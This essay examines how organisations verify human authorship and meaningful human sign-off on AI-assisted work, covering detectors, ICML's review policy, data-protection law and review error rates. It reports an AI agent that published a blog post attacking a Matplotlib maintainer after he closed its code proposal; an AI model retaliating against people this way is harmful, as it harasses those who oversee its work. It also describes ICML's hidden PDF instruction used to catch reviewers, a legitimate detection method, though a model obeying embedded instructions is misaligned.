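Universities faced this problem sooner than most employers. Some now divide assessment into two kinds, which the University of Sydney calls secure and open. In a secure assessment, such as an invigilated exam, an oral or a practical, staff watch the student work and decide what help to allow. In an open assessment, such as an essay written at home, students may use AI. The argument for allowing it is that a ban couldn't be enforced, so students who obeyed it would compete against those who didn't.

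The split seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it has a price.

A three-hour exam cannot test whether someone can sustain a research project for six months, and supervised sessions are harder on students who live far away or freeze when watched. The degree's value as evidence also comes to depend on the supervised part, so that part has to cover everything a graduate must be able to do alone. An oral exam on a project written at home is a useful compromise. It tests whether the student understands the work, which is often what an employer wants to know, but it doesn't show who wrote each sentence.

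An employer can supervise a sample of the work. If a bank wants each new lending manager to write thirty risk assessments without AI, it might have them write three in a room with no AI available and compare those with the other twenty-seven. Nerves or lack of time could also explain a sharp difference, so it justifies a conversation but not a dismissal.

### Drafts and signatures

Drafts, version histories and activity logs are easier evidence to collect. Fortune (2026) published an essay by a memoirist who disclosed using AI and "keeps the receipts" in plain-text files on a hard drive. Such records can show how a text developed over months, including what the writer abandoned or reconsidered. But a person can retype what a chatbot wrote, and AI can produce a plausible series of drafts. Records are most useful to honest people who need to answer an accusation, if they kept them from the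 start.

A signed attestation relies on the threat of a penalty. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, lets writers put its mark on a book if they sign an agreement that the book contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text (*Human Authored FAQ*). The Guild knows of no truly reliable test for such text, so it doesn't vet the books. It verifies each author's identity, limits how many new titles an author can register in a year, and keeps a public database. An author who lies breaches the licence, infringes the trademark and may be committing consumer fraud.

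Literary Hub reported that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles since the scheme began in January 2025. An outside company, Veriff, checks each author's identity, but nobody checks the book, so Literary Hub was wrong to write that authors submit their work for third-party verification.

Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, said of a similar ban on AI in the Nebula Awards that it was not a real policy unless detection tools enforced it. The Guild responds to such criticism that publishers already rely on authors' signed promises that their books are original, and that nobody calls those contracts an honour system. The comparison is only partly convincing. Some reader may recognise a plagiarist's source, but AI-generated text usually has no original to find, so a false promise is less likely to be discovered. But a signed promise can cover conduct that no test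 of the text could reveal. For example, the Guild considers that using AI to develop characters and plot goes against the spirit of the mark, even if the author then writes every word.

### What a detector's flag is worth

AI-text detectors estimate from the wording whether AI wrote a passage. The probability that a flagged text is AI-made depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, the share of all the texts checked that are AI-made. So if a detector catches 80% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, a flagged text is not necessarily 99% certain to be AI-made.

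| Out of 1,000 texts | If 10% are AI-made | If 1% are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts caught | 80 of 100 | 8 of 10 |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 9 of 900 | 9.9 of 990 |
| Total flagged | 89 | 17.9 |
| Innocent share of those flagged | About 10% | About 55% |

If *p* is the share of texts written by AI, *s* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of human texts it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged texts that people wrote is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]. With these rates, half of the flagged writers are innocent when about 1.2% of texts are written by AI, and more than half are innocent when the percentage is lower.

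If a detector has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, a student who submits forty essays they wrote themselves has about a 33% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. If the detector instead reacts to a student's style, the errors will fall repeatedly on the same few people, and a second flag will add little evidence to the first. Error rates also change over time, because writers can edit AI text to evade detection and new models write differently from old ones.

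### How ICML caught its reviewers

ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, avoided most of these errors. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) announced two tracks to accommodate researchers' differing views on AI in peer review. Policy A banned large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at every stage of reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or write the review. Authors could insist on Policy A if those among them who were also reviewers were willing to follow it. Everyone assigned to Policy A had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

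*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that a human reader would not see, telling a language model to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, which allows more than ten billion pairs. A reviewer who happened to use ten of the dictionary's phrases would have about one chance in 320 million of including the chosen pair. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was reporting it. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even a single Policy A review at 0.0001.

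They found 795 breaches, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the author reviewing in return for the paper's consideration had broken the rule. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews. If ICML had relied on the detector in the example above, and 1% of the tested reviews had been AI-made, more than half of the flagged reviews would have been written by humans.

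The method establishes only that a reviewer used a language model at some point, and Agarwal and colleagues did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. It also misses many cases. Most models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but reviewers could avoid detection by removing the instruction or rewriting the output, and the trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Most of the 506 reviewers it caught therefore probably uploaded a paper and pasted back the answer. The organisers took no action under Policy B, where a planted phrase could hardly show whether AI had polished a review or written it, so they still depended on reviewers' honesty to keep AI from doing the judging.

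### How matplotlib recognised an agent

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In response to a surge of poor AI-assisted contributions, the project required a human in the loop for any new code, and that person had to show that they understood the changes. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, explains the rule in a post reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

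On 10 February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed replacing one function with a faster alternative in several places, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the discussion. The account belonged to an AI agent. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, notes that the proposal answered an issue labelled "Good first issue". The project reserves such issues for newcomers to learn on, so the quality of the code is irrelevant. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him as insecure and prejudiced.

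In an interview with an actuarial magazine (Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*), Shambaugh said he "totally got lucky" in recognising the agent. He explained that its website identified it as an agent and that its prose did not read like a person's, a clue he expects to become much less reliable. Its activity log later showed 59 hours of continuous operation. No person could have steered it for all of that time, though someone might have for part of it. Adler and colleagues suggested looking for such continuous activity, but an operator could hide it by running the agent only in office hours.

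The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and claimed to have been hands-off. Shambaugh thinks that is probably true, but he saw no way to identify the person without subpoenaing GitHub, which hosts the code, and then an email provider. A personhood credential could have let GitHub suspend the operator's account and any others they had verified. It would not have revealed the operator's name or helped anyone decide whether a newcomer had written their own code.

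Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now bars AI agents from interacting directly with the project, and maintainers close AI-generated proposals on issues reserved for newcomers. Contributors may use AI to understand the existing code or get ideas, but not to solve problems that would otherwise be beyond them. The form for new proposals includes a question about whether and how they used AI. Much of this relies on contributors answering honestly. Contributors must also understand the changes they submit, which is easier to enforce because a maintainer can question them. They can pass a written question to a chatbot, but that would be harder in a live conversation.

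### Who pays for proof

Stronger proof usually requires more surveillance. A log detailed enough to suggest authorship also records when somebody worked, how often they paused and what they deleted. An employer that collects it to check for AI may be tempted to use it to measure effort. Credentials can also spread beyond their original purpose. DiResta recalls that the US Social Security number began in 1936 as a way to track payments and gradually became a general identifier for taxes, banking and student loans. In a survey she helped to run, over three-quarters of respondents were willing to use credentials with banks or health services, but only about a quarter were willing to use them on social media.

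Some people cannot supply the proof. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document, and they warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Biometric checks don't require papers, but they exclude other people, such as manual labourers whose fingerprints have worn away. According to DiResta, failed checks in India's Aadhaar identity system have reportedly kept eligible people from food rations. Issuers can reduce the problem by accepting several kinds of evidence, including another person's testimony. An organisation can often avoid the problem by asking for less proof. For example, an organisation running a petition may only need to count each person once, which doesn't require their passports.

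A false accusation harms the wrongly accused person most, and they may be unable to clear themselves, since few people can prove that they wrote something alone. A detector's flag is therefore a good reason to check drafts or discuss the work with the person, but it is too weak to justify a penalty by itself. ICML had far better evidence and had warned reviewers that their own papers could be rejected if they broke the rules. Even so, its penalty also affected co-authors who may not have known how their colleague was reviewing. Penalizing only the reviewer, for example with a ban on submitting the following year, would have spared them.

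## Human-preferred tasks: what counts as a real and disclosed sign-off

AI may do much of the work on a human-preferred task, but the organisation must disclose the arrangement and show that a named person approved the result before it took effect. Both conditions are easy to meet superficially. A manager can click "approve" two hundred times in a day, and a company can mention AI in a privacy policy that nobody opens. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried to separate real approvals from empty ones, mostly for decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, and their tests are also useful for work that no law covers.

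### Who prefers a person

"Preferred" is ambiguous because the preference for human involvement may belong to the person affected, the worker or the organisation. A borrower may want a manager to look at her application so that she can explain her unusual accounts. The lending manager may want to keep writing risk assessments because he enjoys the work or fears for his job. The bank may want his approval because bad loans cost it money.

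These wishes can conflict. Many borrowers would rather get an answer from a machine in a minute than wait days for a manager's. Shao and colleagues had workers rate what they wanted AI to do for them but did not survey those workers' customers.

A bank should record whose preference it is acting on, because that determines who can waive the requirement for human approval. If borrowers want a person involved, the bank can let each of them choose. If only the bank wants one, it can drop the approval when the evidence shows that it adds nothing. The bank should consider a preference held only by staff, but it seems a weak reason to keep a customer waiting. Whoever holds the preference, the approval is compulsory for staff once the bank has put the task in this category.

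### Approving, correcting and deciding afresh

Suppose an AI assesses the risk of lending to a bakery and recommends refusing the loan. A manager who merely approves the assessment reads it and either accepts it or sends it back. She can check whether it is coherent and follows the bank's policy, but she would have to open the accounts to notice that the AI had treated the purchase of an oven as a yearly expense. She could then correct the figure and perhaps the recommendation. To decide afresh, she would read the accounts, talk to the baker and form her own view of the loan, preferably before looking at the AI's.

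Each of these can be a valid sign-off, but they suit different tasks. Reading is enough for a delivery notice, because a mistake is visible in the text. A loan refusal can be well written and wrong, so the person approving it needs to see the evidence behind it. An organisation that tells staff only to "review" AI results should expect many of them to do the quickest check that counts as a review.

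A sign-off also has to come before the result takes effect, so an appeal, which comes later and only if somebody asks for it, doesn't count as one. Several of the laws below give people a right to a human review after the decision. That right is valuable, but a bank that refuses loans automatically and reconsiders them on request has still automated the refusals.

### The European test and the Uber fine

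The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone.

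Article 22 applies to solely automated decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a benefit or online credit. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

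Under 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision counts as solely automated unless the human involvement is meaningful and more than a token gesture, as LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains. A company therefore can't escape the article by paying someone to click a button, as a literal reading of "solely" would allow. The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance adds that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it.

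In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to an earlier stage. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that lenders use. The court held that the score can be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo recounts. A bank clerk's signature on the refusal may therefore come too late to make the decision a human one, because the judgment shifts attention from the last person in the chain to the step that settled the outcome. "Strongly" is a matter of degree, though, and a lender who weighs the score against a borrower's accounts and explanation is in a much better position than one who refuses everyone who scores below a threshold.

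The largest recent penalty was for decisions that no person reviewed. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber over events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud or customer ratings were too low, and permanently when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were deactivated. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the practices but has appealed the fine, and no court had made a final ruling by October.

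Uber disputes some of the facts, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, the Dutch authority also counted temporary suspensions for suspected fraud as automated decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that handled the original complaint. These suspensions affected drivers significantly because blocked drivers could not earn. Having a person make the final decision does not help a driver whose income the software has already cut off. The case gives little guidance on how much review would have been enough, since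 the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention".

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would loosen Article 22 by replacing the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that a company could then fully automate a decision even if a human alternative was available. The change was still a proposal when the Dutch regulator announced Uber's fine, so companies should not plan around it yet.

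### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the idea of meaningful involvement but made less depend on it. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they don't apply retroactively. Under Article 22A, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour.

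An organisation that fails the test in the EU needs one of the narrow exceptions. In the UK, it may usually go ahead unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. It must still provide safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

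The Act that introduced these articles does not define "meaningful", though ministers may clarify it by regulation, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. As a practical test for employers, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* requires that a person be able to influence a recruitment decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

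### California asks for corroboration

California's new law on dismissals describes more concretely what a reviewer has to do. Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

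Corroboration is a stricter standard than approval because it requires a second source, but that source adds little if it depends on the first. A supervisor's evaluation that repeats the productivity score adds no information, and neither does a warning that the same software issued last month.

SmarterArticles compares SB 947 with Amazon's practice at a Baltimore warehouse, where the company dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. Amazon's lawyer wrote that the system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. In response to criticism, the company said supervisors could override the system. A power to override doesn't show much human involvement unless somebody examines the cases and sometimes uses it. SB 947 at least obliges the reviewer to look for evidence, but a worker cannot sue if the reviewer fails to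 do so. Only public authorities can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $500 per violation.

### Colorado puts the burden of proof on the employer

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers a wider range of decisions, including those on education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. Under the law, most of a company's duties depend on whether an automated output "materially influences" such a decision. An output does so if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and also affects the outcome, for example by ranking people, scoring them or limiting the options.

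Nobody outside the company can see how much weight a manager gave to a score. The state's attorney general adopted rules to address this on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes Rule 6.2, under which a rank, score, classification or recommendation is presumed to be a material influence if the company reviewed it before or during the decision. To rebut the presumption, the company can offer evidence on whether the person who decided analysed substantial information apart from the output, and whether they had enough time, the relevant expertise and the authority to reach their own conclusion.

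In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she simply hires the first name on the ranked list.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption should be narrowed to match the statute. The objection has some force, since the statute requires an output to have affected the outcome, while the rule presumes that it did if someone looked at it. But only the employer knows what its manager read and for how long, so rejected candidates who had to prove that the score mattered would almost never succeed.

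A company might respond by hiding the scores from managers until they have decided, which would be an improvement. But it might also hide the scores by having software remove the weakest candidates first, and that would be worse.

Staney noted in December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027.

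| Law | When it applies | What it asks of the person | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision is solely automated | Involvement that is more than a token gesture | In force; the Commission has proposed loosening it |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement | Real influence on the decision; the Act gives no definition | In force since 5 February 2026 |
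| California SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss | Corroboration from other information | Applies from 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An output materially influences a decision in a listed field | On request, a review by a trained person with authority to override | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold |

### Information, time, competence and authority

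Meaningful human involvement depends on four conditions that recur across these laws, though no single text states them all equally well. Colorado's statute comes closest, defining a meaningful review as one by a trained person who can approve, change or override the decision, considers the available primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also know the tool's purpose and limitations and the main factors behind its output. Staney's account of the rules adds that having enough time is part of the evidence that a manager decided independently.

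To have enough information, a reviewer needs access to the evidence as well as the AI's account of it. Many approval screens fail here because they show a recommendation and a paragraph of reasons but provide no easy way to open the documents. Even if the reasons are accurate, a reviewer who sees nothing else can check only whether they are consistent with each other.

Organisations seldom calculate how much time reviewers have for each case, although it is easy to do. A reviewer who handles 200 results in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. That may be ample for an address change, but it is far too little for a contested dismissal, and no training will make up the difference. An organisation should first set the time per case, then use it to work out how many reviewers it needs.

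Competence covers both the subject and the tool. An experienced lending manager may not know how the software fails, and an analyst who does may not recognise a financially sound bakery. The EU's AI Act likewise requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody specifies who these people should be or how a company should meet the requirement.

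Authority looks like the easiest condition to meet but is probably the hardest. Nearly every reviewer has a "reject" button, but their authority exists only on paper if rejections require a written justification and approvals don't, or if managers treat a slow queue as poor performance. SmarterArticles recalls a term that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced in 2019 for the result, the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failures of a system they barely control. A reviewer who answers for the outcome should therefore be able to stop the queue, ask for more information and report that the tool is unreliable.

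### The recruiter who sees only the top of the list

Four hundred people apply for a job. An AI ranks them and passes the top twenty to a recruiter, who reads all twenty applications carefully, interviews eight people and hires the one the AI ranked eleventh. She has the evidence, a week to consider it, fifteen years of experience and full authority to choose. Her review of those twenty people is excellent, but it doesn't cover the other 380 applicants.

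She never saw the other 380 applications, so she couldn't review them or correct a mistake about any of them, however competent she was. The AI made the decision that mattered to those applicants, even though she signed off on the final choice.

The European rules seem to lead to the same answer. The GDPR's recitals give recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant automated decision, and the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests treating the ranking as the decision when it determines who is eliminated. The process also fails the UK test, because nobody could influence the 380 rejections before they took effect. Colorado's statute expressly includes outputs that limit or rank the options. An August draft of its rules, described in Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions*, also mentioned outputs that screen what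 the decision-maker sees. SB 947 would not help these applicants, because it covers workers whom an employer disciplines or dismisses.

Suppose the company asks the recruiter to read a random 20 of the 380 rejected applications. This is a sensible but weak check on the AI. If 19 of the 380 were good enough to interview, there would be about a 35% chance that her sample included none of them. Whatever she finds, the other 360 applicants still haven't had a human decision.

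Treating the work as two tasks is more honest. Choosing among the twenty is human-preferred, and the recruiter signs off on it. Reducing 400 applications to twenty is fully automated, and the company has to justify that separately or pay people to read the applications. Treating both as one task with a person at the end conceals the automated part from the applicants and probably from the company's own managers.

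### What a useful notice contains

Disclosure lets the person affected check the sign-off. The baker knows the oven was a one-off purchase, so she is the person most likely to notice the mistake if the bank tells her what it relied on. A sentence such as "We may use automated tools to support our decisions" gives her nothing to check.

A notice should cover what the AI did, who approved the result and how to contest it. The bank could tell the loan applicant that software read her last two years of accounts and recommended refusal because her yearly costs exceeded her income. It could then name the lending manager who checked the accounts and agreed, and say that the applicant can send corrections to a different manager, who will reply within two weeks. Such a notice takes three sentences and commits the bank to specific claims that she or a regulator can later check against its records.

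Colorado's statute requires two notices. Before the decision, the company must disclose that it uses such technology, though a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the company has thirty days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it, and to explain how to get more information, correct personal data and ask for human review. The right to that review is limited to what is "commercially reasonable", which could be a large exception for companies that handle thousands of applications. According to Staney, the adopted rules bar AI from assisting in the review.

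A comment on those rules, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, argues that people need to be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. That seems right, and it requires more than a list of data categories. Somebody can dispute a ground such as "your costs in 2025 exceeded your income", but not a category such as "financial history". The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in February 2025, in a case about automated credit assessment. Rijo reports that, under the ruling, companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and a company claiming a trade secret must put the claim to a court or authority.

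Naming the approver makes them answerable, but it can also expose them to abuse. A benefits office that has refused payments to an angry applicant may have good reason to give only a job title and a case number. It should still record the name internally and make sure complaints reach someone who can identify the reviewer. Notices also have to reach people who don't know they have any rights. According to PPC Land, a survey by the Dutch authority found nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

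### When a real sign-off removes the duty to disclose

The law often accepts either a careful approval or an honest notice instead of requiring both. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the plainest example. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written account of a council meeting without a label if an editor has reviewed it and the paper takes responsibility for it.

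There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Readers mainly need to know whether they can rely on the article and whom to blame if it's wrong, and they know both when the newspaper takes responsibility for it. Newspapers also don't disclose which paragraphs a junior reporter drafted. The exemption's weakness is that the publisher judges its own review. The article goes unlabelled whether an editor skimmed it for ten seconds or telephoned three councillors to check it, and readers have no reason to ask which happened.

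Colorado's rules have a similar effect. If the hiring manager in the example rebuts the presumption that the score materially influenced her decision, the company's duties under the statute no longer apply, including the duty to give notice. As a result, the candidate whose application received the most careful human attention may learn the least about the AI involved. The statute also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review of administrative processing, but a summary that leaves out the oven could mislead the lending manager as badly as a low score.

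SB 947 is closer to the human-preferred category because it requires both human corroboration and disclosure. After a dismissal, the employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. The employer must also say whom to contact and how to request a description of the data. Newsom vetoed the bill's predecessor in 2025, criticising its additional requirement for advance notice as too unfocused.

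An organisation that wants to use the human-preferred category properly should therefore disclose AI's part in the work even where a thorough review has removed the legal duty to do so, though disclosure may put it at a disadvantage.

### What disclosure costs

People tend to think less of work, and of workers, when they learn that AI was involved. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who didn't mention it. An organisation that discloses its use of AI is therefore at a disadvantage against a competitor that doesn't mention its own, at least until somebody exposes the competitor.

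Disclosure can also change how people work with AI. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to categorise images. Each worker gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. An evaluator's ratings would decide who was offered more work at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had changed their answers to match the AI's.

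Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator saw only their accuracy, and in 26.2% when their reliance on the AI was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers didn't improve, and they became no better at choosing when to follow the AI. They turned down good advice even though Almog had told them that the evaluator would judge them on expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task.

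Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their strong record didn't remove the effect. Workers could also choose a trait for the employer to praise in public feedback. The share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled if the feedback would also show their use of AI. Their fears were well founded. Almog rehired some of them to evaluate others, with pay that depended on choosing accurate partners. They penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer.

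The experiment tested what happens when an employer can see how much each worker relies on AI, using a task far simpler than approving a loan. Telling a customer that AI drafted an assessment and a manager approved it is a different kind of disclosure, because it doesn't reveal how often that manager agrees with AI. The result is more worrying for organisations that monitor their reviewers. A manager who approves 98% of AI results may be careless, or the AI may be right 98% of the time, and it's impossible to tell which from the approval rate alone.

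Colorado's rules may add to the pressure, because they treat a decision that departs from the AI's output as evidence that the person decided independently. A single departure is fair evidence about that case, but an employer that collected departures to protect itself would teach its reviewers to disagree just to create a record, and some applicants would get worse decisions. The employer would do better to keep notes of what each reviewer read and why they agreed, and to judge reviewers on whether their decisions were right.

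## Does human sign-off improve decisions?

A bank manager who approves 98% of an AI's results may be improving the bank's decisions or making them worse. To find out which, the bank needs to know how often the AI is wrong, how often she corrects its errors, and how often she changes a result that was already right. People tend to forget the last of these because they assume review can only remove mistakes.

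### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the AI errs in a share *p* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct results. The error rate after review is then *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, where the first term is the errors she missed and the second is the errors she introduced.

A reviewer who corrects half of an AI's errors but spoils 1% of its correct results reduces the error rate only if the AI is wrong more than about 2% of the time. If the AI gets 4% of 10,000 cases wrong, she corrects 200 errors and introduces 96, which cuts the error rate to 2.96%. If it gets only 1% wrong, she corrects 50 and introduces 99, which raises the error rate to 1.49%. She breaks even when *pd* = (1 − *p*)*f*, or *p* = *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of errors she corrects and *f* is the share of correct results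 she spoils.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected per 10,000 cases | Errors introduced per 10,000 cases | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 90 | 5.90% |
| 4% | 200 | 96 | 2.96% |
| 2% | 100 | 98 | 1.98% |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 1.49% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 1.05% |

As AI improves, a sign-off that used to reduce errors can start adding them, even if the reviewer is as good as ever. Review reduces errors only if *d*/*f* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the chance that the reviewer changes a wrong result, and *f* is the chance that she changes a right one. When the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, she must be more than 24 times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one. At 1%, she must be more than 99 times as likely. This reviewer is 50 times as likely, so her review reduces errors at 4% but adds them at 1%.

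She could try changing fewer results, but she would probably then correct fewer errors too. The errors may also become harder to spot, since a better AI has presumably stopped making the obvious ones.

Review works better for mistakes that a reviewer can prove. A manager who finds the invoice for the baker's oven knows that the AI was wrong to treat it as a yearly expense, and she will hardly ever replace a right figure with a wrong one on evidence like that. If *f* is close to zero, review can reduce errors even when the AI makes very few. The risk of adding errors is greatest when a reviewer replaces the AI's overall judgment with her own and has no further evidence to check it against.

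### What an error rate leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. At the 1% error rate, the reviewer introduces about twice as many errors as she corrects, but review still reduces total harm if the errors she corrects are on average more than twice as harmful as the ones she introduces. That could easily be true at a bank, where she might stop a few ruinous loans while asking many sound borrowers for another document. An organisation can make this more likely by making cautious changes easy and requiring a second opinion for risky ones.

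Human review also serves purposes other than accuracy. An applicant may want somebody to hear her explanation, and the public may want somebody to answer for a serious decision. These are good reasons to accept a somewhat higher error rate, but an organisation that relies on them should find out how much higher it is.

### Does AI help people, or do people help AI?

The case for sign-off depends on whether the person improves the AI's results. A study can show this only if it also measures the AI working alone. Most studies of people working with AI instead test whether the AI improves people's results.

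The best evidence that AI helps people comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or reading with AI support. The AI sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious findings. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

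Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was no worse. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

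The trial is strong evidence for AI-supported screening, at least in one national programme with one AI system. It can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because at least one radiologist read each scan, leaving no AI-only group for comparison.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did include that comparison. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The radiologist may therefore have helped find a few more cancers, but the margins of error overlap (1.00 to 1.09 and 0.93 to 1.04). These ratios also don't include false alarms.

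### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

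On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to a sign-off.

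Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and their involvement lowered accuracy from 73% to 69%. In identifying birds, which people did better than the AI, people and the AI together reached 90%.

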